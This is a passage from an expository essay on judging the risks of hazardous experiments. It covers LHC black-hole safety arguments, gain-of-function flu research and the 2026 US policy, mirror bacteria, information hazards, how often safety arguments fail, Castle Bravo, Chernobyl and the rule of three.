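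The number of natural collisions matters too. Suppose the equivalent of a million LHC programmes has occurred in nature without a disaster. If one programme would cause $\lambda$ disasters on average, the probability of none in a million programmes is $e^{-1{,}000{,}000\,\lambda}$. This falls below 5 per cent once $\lambda$ exceeds three in a million, so a reviewer could rule out a larger risk with 95 per cent confidence. She doesn't need to know how a disaster would happen, but the natural collisions must be equivalent and she must be able to tell that no disaster has occurred. Both conditions were problems for the original argument.

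Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, examined whether the collisions are equivalent. According to standard theory, any black hole made at the LHC would evaporate in about $10^{-27}$ seconds. Giddings and Mangano assumed instead that the black holes were stable, to see whether other evidence would still rule out harm.

A cosmic ray strikes an almost stationary target, so whatever it creates flies on at nearly the speed of light. The LHC's two beams meet head-on, and some of what they create could move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. If cosmic rays have created black holes here, the Earth may therefore have survived only because they passed straight through it.

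Giddings and Mangano found that the Earth would stop electrically charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones, because charged particles lose energy steadily in matter. The long survival of the Earth and Sun is therefore good evidence that charged black holes are harmless. A neutral black hole would interact only through gravity, so it would hit something only about once on its way through the Earth, and even the Sun couldn't reliably stop it.

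They repaired the argument with white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop neutral black holes too. In some theories with extra dimensions, gravity departs from its familiar strength below a certain distance, and that distance determines how fast a trapped black hole would grow. If it is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. Every distance falls in at least one of these ranges, so no dangerous case remains.

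Where Giddings and Mangano were unsure, they assumed the worst, which meant that black holes would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside the stars. They also assumed that most high-energy cosmic rays are heavy nuclei, which would make fewer black holes than protons would, although the evidence increasingly pointed to protons.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that people can only ask whether collisions destroy planets if their own planet has survived. Even if such disasters were common, everyone asking would still find their own planet intact, so the Earth's survival alone isn't enough to show that collisions are safe. The survival of white dwarfs avoids this problem, because if collisions destroyed white dwarfs, people would still be alive to notice that some were missing.

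The strangelet argument needed a similar revision. Ord and colleagues describe how the safety study for an earlier American collider relied on collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets these collisions produced, and new stars would take them in as they formed. If strangelets were dangerous, astronomers would have seen the effects on those stars.

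*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a legal study of how a court might handle a request to stop the LHC, found that a 2003 safety report had relied on the assumption that black holes would evaporate. The 2008 report claimed to build on it but relied almost entirely on cosmic rays. Johnson adds that Giddings and Mangano's work depended on eight particular white dwarfs, whereas the official report used the phrase "no conceivable danger". A reviewer should read the calculation, because a confident summary doesn't show which observations the safety argument depends on.

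### Surrogate experiments

If nobody can calculate the answer and no natural event has already revealed it, researchers may be able to run a surrogate experiment, a safer stand-in for the real one. A chemist might heat a few grams in an adiabatic calorimeter as a surrogate for a full vessel. The developers of TGN1412 used monkeys as surrogates for people, but the monkeys' reactions to the drug did not predict the human ones.

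A surrogate is useful to the extent that its result matches that of the real trial. In the table, the assumed rate of agreement is the same whether the real trial would be dangerous or safe. The table shows what a reviewer would learn if she began with even odds of danger, and how far a reassuring result would lower her estimate if she began at 1 per cent.

| How often the surrogate agrees with the real trial | Expected information, starting from even odds (bits) | Danger left after a reassuring result, starting from 1% |
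|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1% |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.43% |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.11% |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.01% |

Even a surrogate that is right 99 times in 100 leaves a danger of one in 10,000, which may be too much if the harm is a pandemic. Repeating the surrogate test doesn't help if every repetition misses the same thing. Ten more monkey studies would still have failed to predict the reaction in London.

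### The dispute over enhanced pathogens

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets because the animals catch and transmit flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people.

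The target question was whether the virus could acquire the ability to spread between mammals, and the hazard was that it could escape and start a pandemic. A secure laboratory separates the two, as a blast shield separates a detonation from an injury. The separation is weaker here because a containment failure could expose everyone, whereas a failed shield exposes one chemist to a few milligrams of explosive. The danger is also greatest when the result is positive, since an escape would be far worse if the virus had acquired the ability.

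Supporters argue that only the experiment can show whether such a trait can arise. The ability to spread depends on how a whole virus behaves in a whole animal, so studies of its parts may not reveal it. Anthony Fauci, who then led the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, wrote in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature and that the need to stay ahead of it was a primary reason for the work. If scientists knew which changes were dangerous, they could look for them in wild viruses and prepare vaccines.

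The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson quotes Fauci's argument to reject it. In *The Fauci factor*, he objects that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits before the controversy, and that virologists have never predicted a pandemic. In August 2026 Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff again defended gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new abilities, as essential for detecting, preventing and treating pandemic diseases. Wain-Hobson replied in *Headwinds and harm* that they had confused ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind, and asked for one example of the dangerous kind helping to produce a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine.

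Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani made the most direct case for surrogates in 2014, in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. From the record of American high-containment laboratories, they took a rate of about two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. Ten laboratories working for ten years would then have a probability of

$$1 - 0.998^{100} = 0.18$$

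of at least one infection. They cited estimates that an infection with a transmissible flu virus would have at least a 10 per cent chance of spreading widely. Multiplying the two gives nearly a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic from a modest research programme. Fouchier objected that they had used figures for laboratories in general, and that his own was far safer because it had stricter containment and vaccinated staff.

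Lipsitch and Galvani proposed that researchers study isolated parts of the virus, use computer models, and compare the genetic sequences of viruses that infect people with those that infect animals. They also wanted more work on vaccines that protect against many strains. None of this requires creating a new virus that can spread.

These alternatives are less direct tests of whether a whole virus can acquire the trait. A change that matters in an isolated protein may do nothing in a complete virus, because its effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes. But that dependence also weakens the original experiments, because a result from one laboratory strain may not apply to the next wild one. The report that the US government commissioned from Gryphon Scientific, quoted in Biosafety Now's *New USG DURC policy*, concluded that such uncertainties "significantly compromise the predictive value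 of molecular markers".

The ferret experiment is itself a surrogate, with ferrets standing in for people and one modified strain for all wild viruses. A positive result shows only that this strain can spread between ferrets, and a negative result shows even less, since another strain or another set of changes might have succeeded. A fair assessment would therefore compare this dangerous surrogate with several safer ones.

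The best alternative to the ferret experiments depends on the question. If a researcher wants to know whether H5N1 can ever spread between mammals, no alternative fully replaces experiments on ferrets. If she wants to know which vaccine to stockpile, she can test vaccines against existing strains and lose much less information. The strongest argument for the ferret experiments applies to the first question, but the public benefits their supporters promise depend mostly on the second.

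### American rules since 2014

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new research that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, and asked laboratories to pause existing work. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and had a panel review proposals case by case. A broader policy followed in 2024, and in January 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set out how it would apply that policy (West and Bohn, 2025, *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*).

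That policy had little time to work before May 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. At the signing, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued that such research doesn't protect anyone from pandemics and might accidentally cause one. Under the order, new rules were due within months, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without any.

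The rules finally came out in July 2026 as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The policy bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions: the work must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or better able to resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Research that merely might produce such an outcome goes to a single independent review body.

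The review body can recommend a project only if it is satisfied that the project does not fall under the ban. Researchers must submit a plan for changing the experiment so that it stays outside the ban. The government will therefore fund a borderline project only if its designers have found a way to learn what they want without producing a prohibited outcome. If a prohibited outcome appears anyway, the researchers must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

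*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the policy as a change from checking a list of pathogens to judging possible consequences. A list is easy to apply but misses anything new. Judging consequences covers new organisms, but it requires a scientist to predict the result of an experiment she is proposing because she doesn't know the result. The policy's test is whether experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely, but it sets no numerical threshold. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic might count as highly unlikely, yet many people would consider it far too high.

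Lipsitch had long wanted stricter controls, but this vagueness made him uneasy. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), he warned that officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious-disease research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) said that shutting down such broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Wain-Hobson called the policy excellent, and in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* he particularly welcomed the review of borderline cases, since no list can anticipate every experiment.

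The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their own guidance and the review system exists. The policy gives them 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed in late July that paused projects would remain paused until NIH had set its own requirements. This affects 40 projects, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. For those projects, small steps and ordinary containment may be enough, and the pause keeps researchers from gaining valuable knowledge.

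### Mirror bacteria

The 2026 policy also bans funding for creating mirror organisms, which nobody has yet made. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and use mostly right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

In December 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium. They feared that it might evade immune systems and the natural enemies of ordinary bacteria, because these defences depend on the shapes of molecules. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several members had considered mirror organisms a long-term goal until their own analysis, published with a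 299-page technical report, changed their minds. The group thought the necessary technology was at least a decade away.

Neither theory nor natural evidence can easily substitute for the experiment here. Ecologists have no theory for calculating how a new form of life would fare in every soil, ocean and animal, whereas physicists could calculate the energy balance of hot air. Cosmic rays are convincing evidence because there have been so many of them, but there may never have been a mirror organism. Nobody has found one, and an ordinary bacterium can't become one by small mutations.

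Researchers can run surrogate experiments with mirror molecules that cannot reproduce, but each experiment tests only one of the conditions for harm. Suppose serious harm requires a mirror bacterium to find enough food, evade immune defences and establish itself in a host. If a reviewer thinks each condition is 50 per cent likely and independent of the others, the probability of harm is 12.5 per cent. Proof that the bacterium can evade immune defences would raise this to 25 per cent, while proof that it could never find enough food would reduce it to zero. Surrogates may therefore settle the question if they show that one necessary condition is impossible.

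The links may not be independent, though. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, on the Russian-language site kz24.news, reports British scientific advisers as saying that reversed molecules might help a bacterium avoid immune defences but also make it less able to infect normal cells. Experiments on separate molecules could confirm the first effect and miss the second. The Straits Times adds that a mirror bacterium would start with fewer nutrients it could use. Without a complete organism, nobody can say how these effects would balance.

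The warning has gained support since 2024. John Glass, a synthetic biologist quoted in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), thinks nearly everyone in the field agrees. According to kz24.news, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 of a possible catastrophe, and in July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want a ban or tight restrictions, but 虎嗅网 reports disagreement over a ban at this stage, and no government had passed a law against the research.

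The case for waiting is stronger for mirror bacteria than it was for bird flu. Wild flu viruses may evolve to spread between people whatever scientists do, so it would be useful to know beforehand whether they can. Mirror bacteria will probably not appear unless someone builds them, and if nobody does, it hardly matters whether they could survive outside a laboratory. The promising medical uses come from individual mirror molecules, which the body breaks down slowly and which chemists can make without building an organism. A ban on mirror organisms would therefore sacrifice little useful knowledge, provided it still allows work on the molecules.

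### When knowing the result is the harm

The surrogates discussed so far reduce the danger of carrying out an experiment. They don't protect against an **information hazard**, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for harm that true information can cause or enable. If the fear is that someone will use the answer to make a weapon, getting it from a computer instead of a dangerous virus doesn't reduce that risk.

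Let $Z$ be the result of the surrogate. A researcher can expect to learn $I(T;Z)$ about the target question from it, and if she publishes the result in full, so can a malicious reader who began with the same beliefs. A surrogate that agrees with the real trial 90 per cent of the time gives each of them 0.53 bits about an evenly balanced question. Making it more accurate helps both equally. Even a perfect surrogate, which would remove all the danger of an accident, would not reduce the danger of misuse.

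In late 2011, with the question of accidents still unsettled, an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the bird flu experiments. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both papers were published in full that year. Withholding the details would have limited misuse, but it would also have limited the main benefit that supporters claimed, because laboratories around the world needed to know which changes were dangerous before they could look for them in wild viruses.

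A yes-or-no answer is less useful to a malicious reader than instructions, but it can still do harm, because people try harder once they know something is possible. A negative result usually does less harm, though it may save malicious readers from spending time on a method that fails. The researcher can't choose which result she gets, so she should decide before the experiment who would learn of a positive one. If no plan for sharing it would be acceptable, she should not run the experiment, or even a surrogate version of it.

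She may also be able to ask a question whose answer mainly helps defenders, such as which vaccine protects against the most strains. An experiment on existing strains may reveal a lot about this but very little about how to make a new strain. Unlike containment, changing the question can make an experiment safe both to run and to publish. It won't always work, since someone who learns which vaccines fail also learns something about how to defeat them.

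The U.S. Government counts information hazards among the harms that can make research ineligible for funding, but it exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern takes part. The exemption ends once someone proposes to make the design in a laboratory. Exempting computational work is reasonable for preventing accidents, because a computer model cannot infect anyone. But if a model could reliably predict which changes make a virus spread, publishing its results could be as dangerous as publishing those of the ferret experiments. The White House plans to have an interagency group monitor biological research that uses AI, but Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban using AI in hazardous biological projects.

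## Estimate the risk that remains if the model is wrong

The chemist with the sealed vessel estimated the danger of her trial at 3 in 100,000. She assumed that a single reaction produces all the heat, that her uncertainty about it follows a bell curve, and that the vessel bursts at a rise of 80 K. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the true danger could be far greater. Wrong assumptions could also understate the danger in the safe set of an optimisation program, whose users often set the confidence bounds by rule of thumb, and in the calculation that a bomb could not ignite the air. A reviewer therefore also has to estimate how likely the safety argument is to be wrong, and how likely harm would be if it were.

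### Danger the argument leaves out

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg show how to combine these quantities in *Probing the Improbable*. Let $X$ mean that the harm occurs, $A$ that the safety argument is sound, and $\neg A$ that it is flawed. Since the argument must be one or the other,

$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } A) + P(X \text{ and } \neg A)$$

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This turns the equation into

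$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

A safety report supplies only $P(X \mid A)$. Suppose it puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader who finds the report convincing might still allow a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Then

$$P(X) = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

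The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the physicists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

When the report puts the danger at one in a billion, a flaw is much more likely to mean that the danger is higher than claimed, because there is almost no room below that figure. With middling probabilities, a flaw could just as well mean that the danger is lower. The correction also matters little when the danger is already substantial, since an extra one in 100,000 is trivial beside a danger of 10 per cent.

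Suppose the chemist allows a 2 per cent chance that she has missed something, such as a second reaction of the kind that destroyed T2 Laboratories, and a one-in-four chance that the vessel would then burst. The risk from an oversight is 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.5 per cent, more than 150 times her original figure. A vessel that withstood 100 K instead of 80 would almost eliminate the risk she originally calculated but might not reduce the risk from an oversight. If she instead heats a few grams of the mixture through the whole temperature range and finds no second reaction, she might cut the chance of an oversight to 0.2 per cent and the total risk to about 0.05 per cent.

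The hardest number to estimate is the probability of harm if the argument is flawed. A reviewer who rejects the argument should believe what she would have believed without it, so she can estimate this probability from how worried she was before she read the report.

### How often safety arguments fail

Nobody keeps statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues borrow rates from other work. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would rise to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong for 1 or 2 per cent of the drugs they give, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained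 errors.

The last figure probably overstates the problem, because most of those errors were slips in rounding or copying, which seldom overturn a conclusion. The retraction rate probably understates it, since editors retract a paper only after someone has noticed a flaw. For a short argument in a familiar field, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed seems a reasonable starting estimate.

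Longer arguments are less trustworthy because each step could contain a mistake. The study of strangelets for the earlier American collider needed about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times that limit.

Ord and colleagues also separate three places where an argument can fail, which tells a reviewer where to look. An argument is sound if its theory $T$ is adequate, its model $M$ applies the theory adequately to the case, and its calculations $C$ are correct:

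$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactivity was producing more heat. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A colleague who repeats the arithmetic would catch an error like NASA's but not one like Kelvin's.

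### The Large Hadron Collider again

*Probing the Improbable* applies the formula to the fear that the LHC might destroy the Earth. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster would have to stay below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues saw no basis for so low a figure. They concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final, though they did not conclude that the collider was dangerous.

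There is some reason to prefer a lower figure, because even if every argument in the report failed, the LHC could make black holes only if space had extra dimensions, which nobody has observed. But a reviewer would have to defend her estimate of how unlikely extra dimensions are, and that defence is the further work Ord and colleagues asked for.

Earlier assurances are a more direct guide to the flaw rate than hospital arithmetic. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts that in 1999 physicists promised that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, then based its assurance on black holes evaporating, until a pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004. The engineers also got simpler physics wrong. A magnet blew apart during a test in 2007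 because its designers had overlooked a basic balance of forces, a mistake that four reviews had missed.

Each time a safety argument weakened, physicists found another for the same conclusion. Johnson suspects that they were working towards a result they had already chosen, and quotes the CERN theorist John Ellis calling the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion". We would also expect this pattern if the collider was safe and physicists were slowly finding better reasons to say so. Either way, individual arguments failed much more often than once in a thousand.

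Johnson also points out that a safety assessment may need the knowledge that the experiment is supposed to provide. Nobody has seen a black hole evaporate, and the LHC might be the first place where anyone does. How long a stable black hole would take to consume the Earth also depends on the number of dimensions of space and time. With nine or more, it would take billions of years, but with five it might take only 300,000. The physicists were therefore unsure of their safety argument partly because they were unsure of the answer to their research question.

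They avoided this problem with an argument that did not depend on the answer. The evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars covers every size of extra dimension at which a black hole could grow dangerously fast. Anyone testing a theory should look for a similar safety argument, one that would still hold if the theory were false.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers wanted to measure the yield to learn how well a new solid fuel worked. The yield would also determine how far the radioactive fallout spread, so the quantity they were measuring was a large part of the danger.

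The highest predicted yield for the Castle Bravo bomb was 6 million tons of TNT, according to *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013), but the bomb produced 15 million. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, reports that fallout reached inhabited islands within hours and overexposed about 665 residents to radiation. Fallout also landed on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

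The usual explanation is that the designers' model left out a reaction. About 40 per cent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which the designers knew would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They treated the rest, lithium-7, as inert. In fact, a fast neutron can split lithium-7 too, releasing tritium and another neutron. Ord and colleagues use this as their main example of a model that failed although the theory behind it was sound. But physicists at Los Alamos reported in 2024 that in modern calculations lithium-7 adds little to the yield. If they are right, the model failed somewhere else. Specialists are still discussing the source of the error 70 years later, but the designers could have allowed for an error of this size without knowing its source.

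The planners of the Castle Bravo test made little allowance for an error in their yield estimate. Warrior Maven's *Those Who Witnessed Castle Bravo Looked Into Armageddon* says that they based the exclusion zone, the positions of many ships and the fallout forecast on a yield of about 5 million tons. Several precautions that looked separate therefore failed together. The explosion also destroyed many of the instruments meant to record it, so the error that caused the harm also reduced what the planners could learn from the test.

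Wellerstein thinks the planners could have avoided the disaster even without knowing the yield or the weather. They set off the bomb on a coral reef, which breaks into particles heavy enough to fall back quickly. He estimates that the fallout would have been roughly a thousand times weaker if the fireball had not touched the ground. An explosion in 1952 had already contaminated a similar reef, but its fallout drifted out to sea, away from the radiation monitors on the islands, and many planners came to believe there had been very little.

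### The Chernobyl turbine test

If the Chernobyl plant lost outside power, its diesel generators would take about a minute to start. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine that had lost its steam would keep spinning long enough to run the cooling pumps in the meantime. They ran this electrical test on the fourth reactor on the night of 25 to 26 April 1986.

The hazard was a surge in the reactor, which had almost nothing to do with the question of how long the turbine could drive the pumps. Someone who heard only that the reactor had exploded would learn nothing about the answer, so the hazard and the question were independent by the telephone test. The engineers could therefore have taken any precaution with the reactor without losing information about the turbine.

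They treated the test as an electrical matter and paid too little attention to the reactor. The plan required the reactor to produce at least 700 megawatts of heat. While the operators were reducing power, it dropped to about 30 megawatts, and they could raise it only to about 200, by withdrawing most of the control rods. At such low power this type of reactor was unstable, because more steam in its cooling channels increased the reaction, which made more steam. The best warning was a figure for how much control the remaining rods provided, but no gauge displayed it continuously. Later calculations put the figure at about half the permitted minimum.

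The operators went ahead and cut off the turbine's steam, and 36 seconds later someone pressed the emergency shutdown button. As the control rods moved in, their graphite tips at first increased the reaction at the bottom of the core. Within seconds the power rose uncontrollably and explosions destroyed the reactor. About 30 workers and firefighters died in the following months.

A better model might have prevented the last step. Reactor engineers had noticed the effect of the rod tips at another plant in 1983, but nobody had made it clear to the operators at Chernobyl. Even without knowing about the tips, the operators could see that the reactor was far from its planned state. The planners at Bikini needed a wider allowance for error in the quantity they were testing, whereas the people running the Chernobyl test needed to watch a different quantity and call off the test when it went wrong.

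### Would this forbid almost anything?

No argument is certain to be sound, so the second term is never zero. If a critic imagines a large enough disaster, even a tiny remaining risk looks intolerable. Ord and colleagues consider someone who refuses to drop a pencil because nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world.

Their answer is that not dropping the pencil might destroy the world too. Nobody knows how either could happen, so there is no reason to think one more likely, and the two fears cancel out. This answer fails when someone has described a specific way for the experiment to cause harm. Some physicists mocked the fear of black holes by saying that quantum mechanics also gives the LHC a minute chance of producing dragons. Johnson replies that the LHC's critics relied on published theories in which this particular machine might make black holes, not on the minute chance that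 quantum mechanics gives to almost any event.

Refusing an experiment also has consequences. Price (2023) points out in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, an essay prompted by the debate over AI risk, that doing nothing is one option among others, and that people must often compare options using rough and disputed probabilities. A reviewer who rejects a vaccine trial should therefore estimate how many people the disease will kill in the meantime, and admit that this estimate may also be wrong. The comparison favours waiting in the case of mirror bacteria, because they will probably never appear unless someone makes them.

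Experimenters can also reduce the second term by finding another argument. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster when the arguments are flawed is 1 in 1,000, adding the second argument lowers the term from one in a million to one in a billion. Ord and colleagues credit the LHC study with this sort of structure. Its arguments are from evaporation, electric charge and the survival of dense stars, and each later argument covers some of the cases in which the one before it fails.

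But the improvement depends heavily on the two arguments being independent. Suppose one flaw in ten comes from an assumption that both arguments share. Both then fail about once in 10,000 times, so the second argument reduces the chance of failure only tenfold, instead of a thousandfold. Two calculations by the same team from the same measurements may be worth little more than one.

According to Price, the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can ignore the remaining risk. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's observation that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid convicting the innocent. By the same reasoning, a one-in-a-million chance of a house fire needs no further study, but the same chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of 1,000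 lives. Most experiments have limited stakes and would easily meet this standard.

The objection still has some force against a critic who invents both a mechanism and an enormous harm. Price admits that any practical response must rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. This is a problem if, as Johnson says, nearly everyone with the expertise has a connection to the experiment. Ord and colleagues suggest assigning one team to assess the risk and another to argue that the experiment is dangerous, and having the teams criticise each other repeatedly. Some of the experts would then have the job of finding flaws, though they would still not be disinterested.

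Ord and colleagues also allow that their own argument may be wrong. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that it is, and that readers should accept a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10 per cent chance that it is right raises the estimated risk to about one in 10 million.

### What a clean record can show

A record of past trials can provide a check that doesn't depend on a theory of how the harm would happen. Suppose that each trial has the same unknown probability $p$ of harm, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ trials all pass without harm is $(1-p)^n$. A reviewer can reject any value of $p$ that would make such a record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value she cannot reject satisfies

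$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ln(1-p) = -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. After 100 trials without harm, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3 per cent.

| Trials without harm | Highest rate that the record leaves open (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
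| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

(The first three rows use the exact equation, because $3/n$ is too high when $n$ is small.)

The first row applies to the 3+3 design in cancer trials. Even if three patients have no severe side effect, the dose could still harm half of those who take it. The last row shows what the chemist would need to confirm her figure of 3 in 100,000 by experience alone.

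The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986 on the programme's 25th flight. According to Price, NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put it at about 1 in 100. The 24 earlier flights ruled out only rates above about 12 per cent, so they could not settle the disagreement. The managers would have needed 300,000 safe flights to rule out rates above their figure in the same way.

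The rule assumes that the next trial resembles the earlier ones. T2's 174 completed batches bound the rate of explosions at 1.7 per cent per batch, but only batches in which the cooling failed tested whether an explosion would follow. If there were three of those, the relevant $n$ would be 3, and the bound would be 63 per cent. The rule is also useless for a disaster that nobody would survive to record.

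Minor accidents can reveal a faulty model sooner than major ones because they happen more often. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a risk estimate correctly predicts them. Suppose the chemist's model predicts that separate batches will scatter around 40 K with a spread of 10 K. About one batch in 50 should pass 60 K. If five in 50 do, she has good reason to reject the model, even though every vessel has held.

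### Stopping on a surprise

Before each trial, the experimenter can write down the range of results the model predicts and agree to stop if the result falls outside it. The chemist expects a rise of 40 K with a spread of 10 K, and her thermometer has an error of 1 K, so 99 per cent of readings should lie between 14 and 66 K. If she reads 70 K, the agreement requires her to stop, even though the vessel held with 10 K to spare and it would be easy to count the trial as a success.

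She had allowed a 2 per cent chance that her model was wrong. Suppose a wrong model would put the reading outside the interval half the time, compared with 1 per cent of the time for a correct one. The probability that the model is wrong is now

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.5}{0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.01} \approx 0.5$$

If there is still a one-in-four chance of a burst when the model is wrong, the risk of a burst in another trial at a new setting has risen from 0.5 per cent to about 13 per cent. A reading inside the interval would only have lowered her estimate of the chance that the model is wrong from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. She has therefore learned most from the run that left her least sure whether the next one is safe.

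The rule also has to cover surprises that seem reassuring. A rise of 5 K would not strain the vessel, but it would mean that she has misunderstood the reaction, and perhaps that unreacted material is building up. At Chernobyl, the first clear warning was that the reactor's power was far too low.

Stopping after a surprising result cannot prevent the harm that result causes, so it would not have helped the islanders near Bikini when Castle Bravo exploded on 1 March 1954. But the rest of the test series could have been stopped. *The Black Hole Case* notes that Castle Romeo, which exploded less than four weeks after Bravo, also exceeded its predicted yield.

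The chemist will sometimes stop for a false alarm. With 99 per cent intervals and a correct model, she has an 18 per cent chance of at least one in 20 trials. Each stop delays her by perhaps a day. If she restarts by widening the interval until the odd reading fits, she has wasted the warning. Before the next full trial, she should say what she thinks the model left out and test that explanation on a few grams.

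## What a learning agent can guarantee when some mistakes are irreversible

The chemist can stop and think when a reading surprises her, but a machine that chooses its own experiments only follows its rule, so its builder has to know beforehand what that rule can guarantee. Control engineers have studied a milder form of this problem since about 1960, when Alexander Feldbaum considered how to control a system whose response isn't known exactly.

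Such a controller has to steer the system towards its goal and also disturb it to learn how it responds, so that it can steer better later. Feldbaum called this *dual control*, as *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains. The controller's uncertainty about how the system will respond is a reason both to act gently and to probe.

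### Caution can stop the learning

Suppose the chemist wants to add a salt to warm a mixture by 10 K, but the salt may either give off or absorb heat as it dissolves. Let $b$ be the change in temperature per gram. Her best guess $\hat b$ is 1 K per gram, with a spread of $\sigma$. The naive rule, which engineers call *certainty equivalence*, is to treat the best guess as the truth and add 10 grams. If $\sigma$ is 3 K per gram, those 10 grams could change the temperature by 10 K, give or take 30 K.

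A cautious rule chooses the amount $u$ that makes the average squared miss as small as possible:

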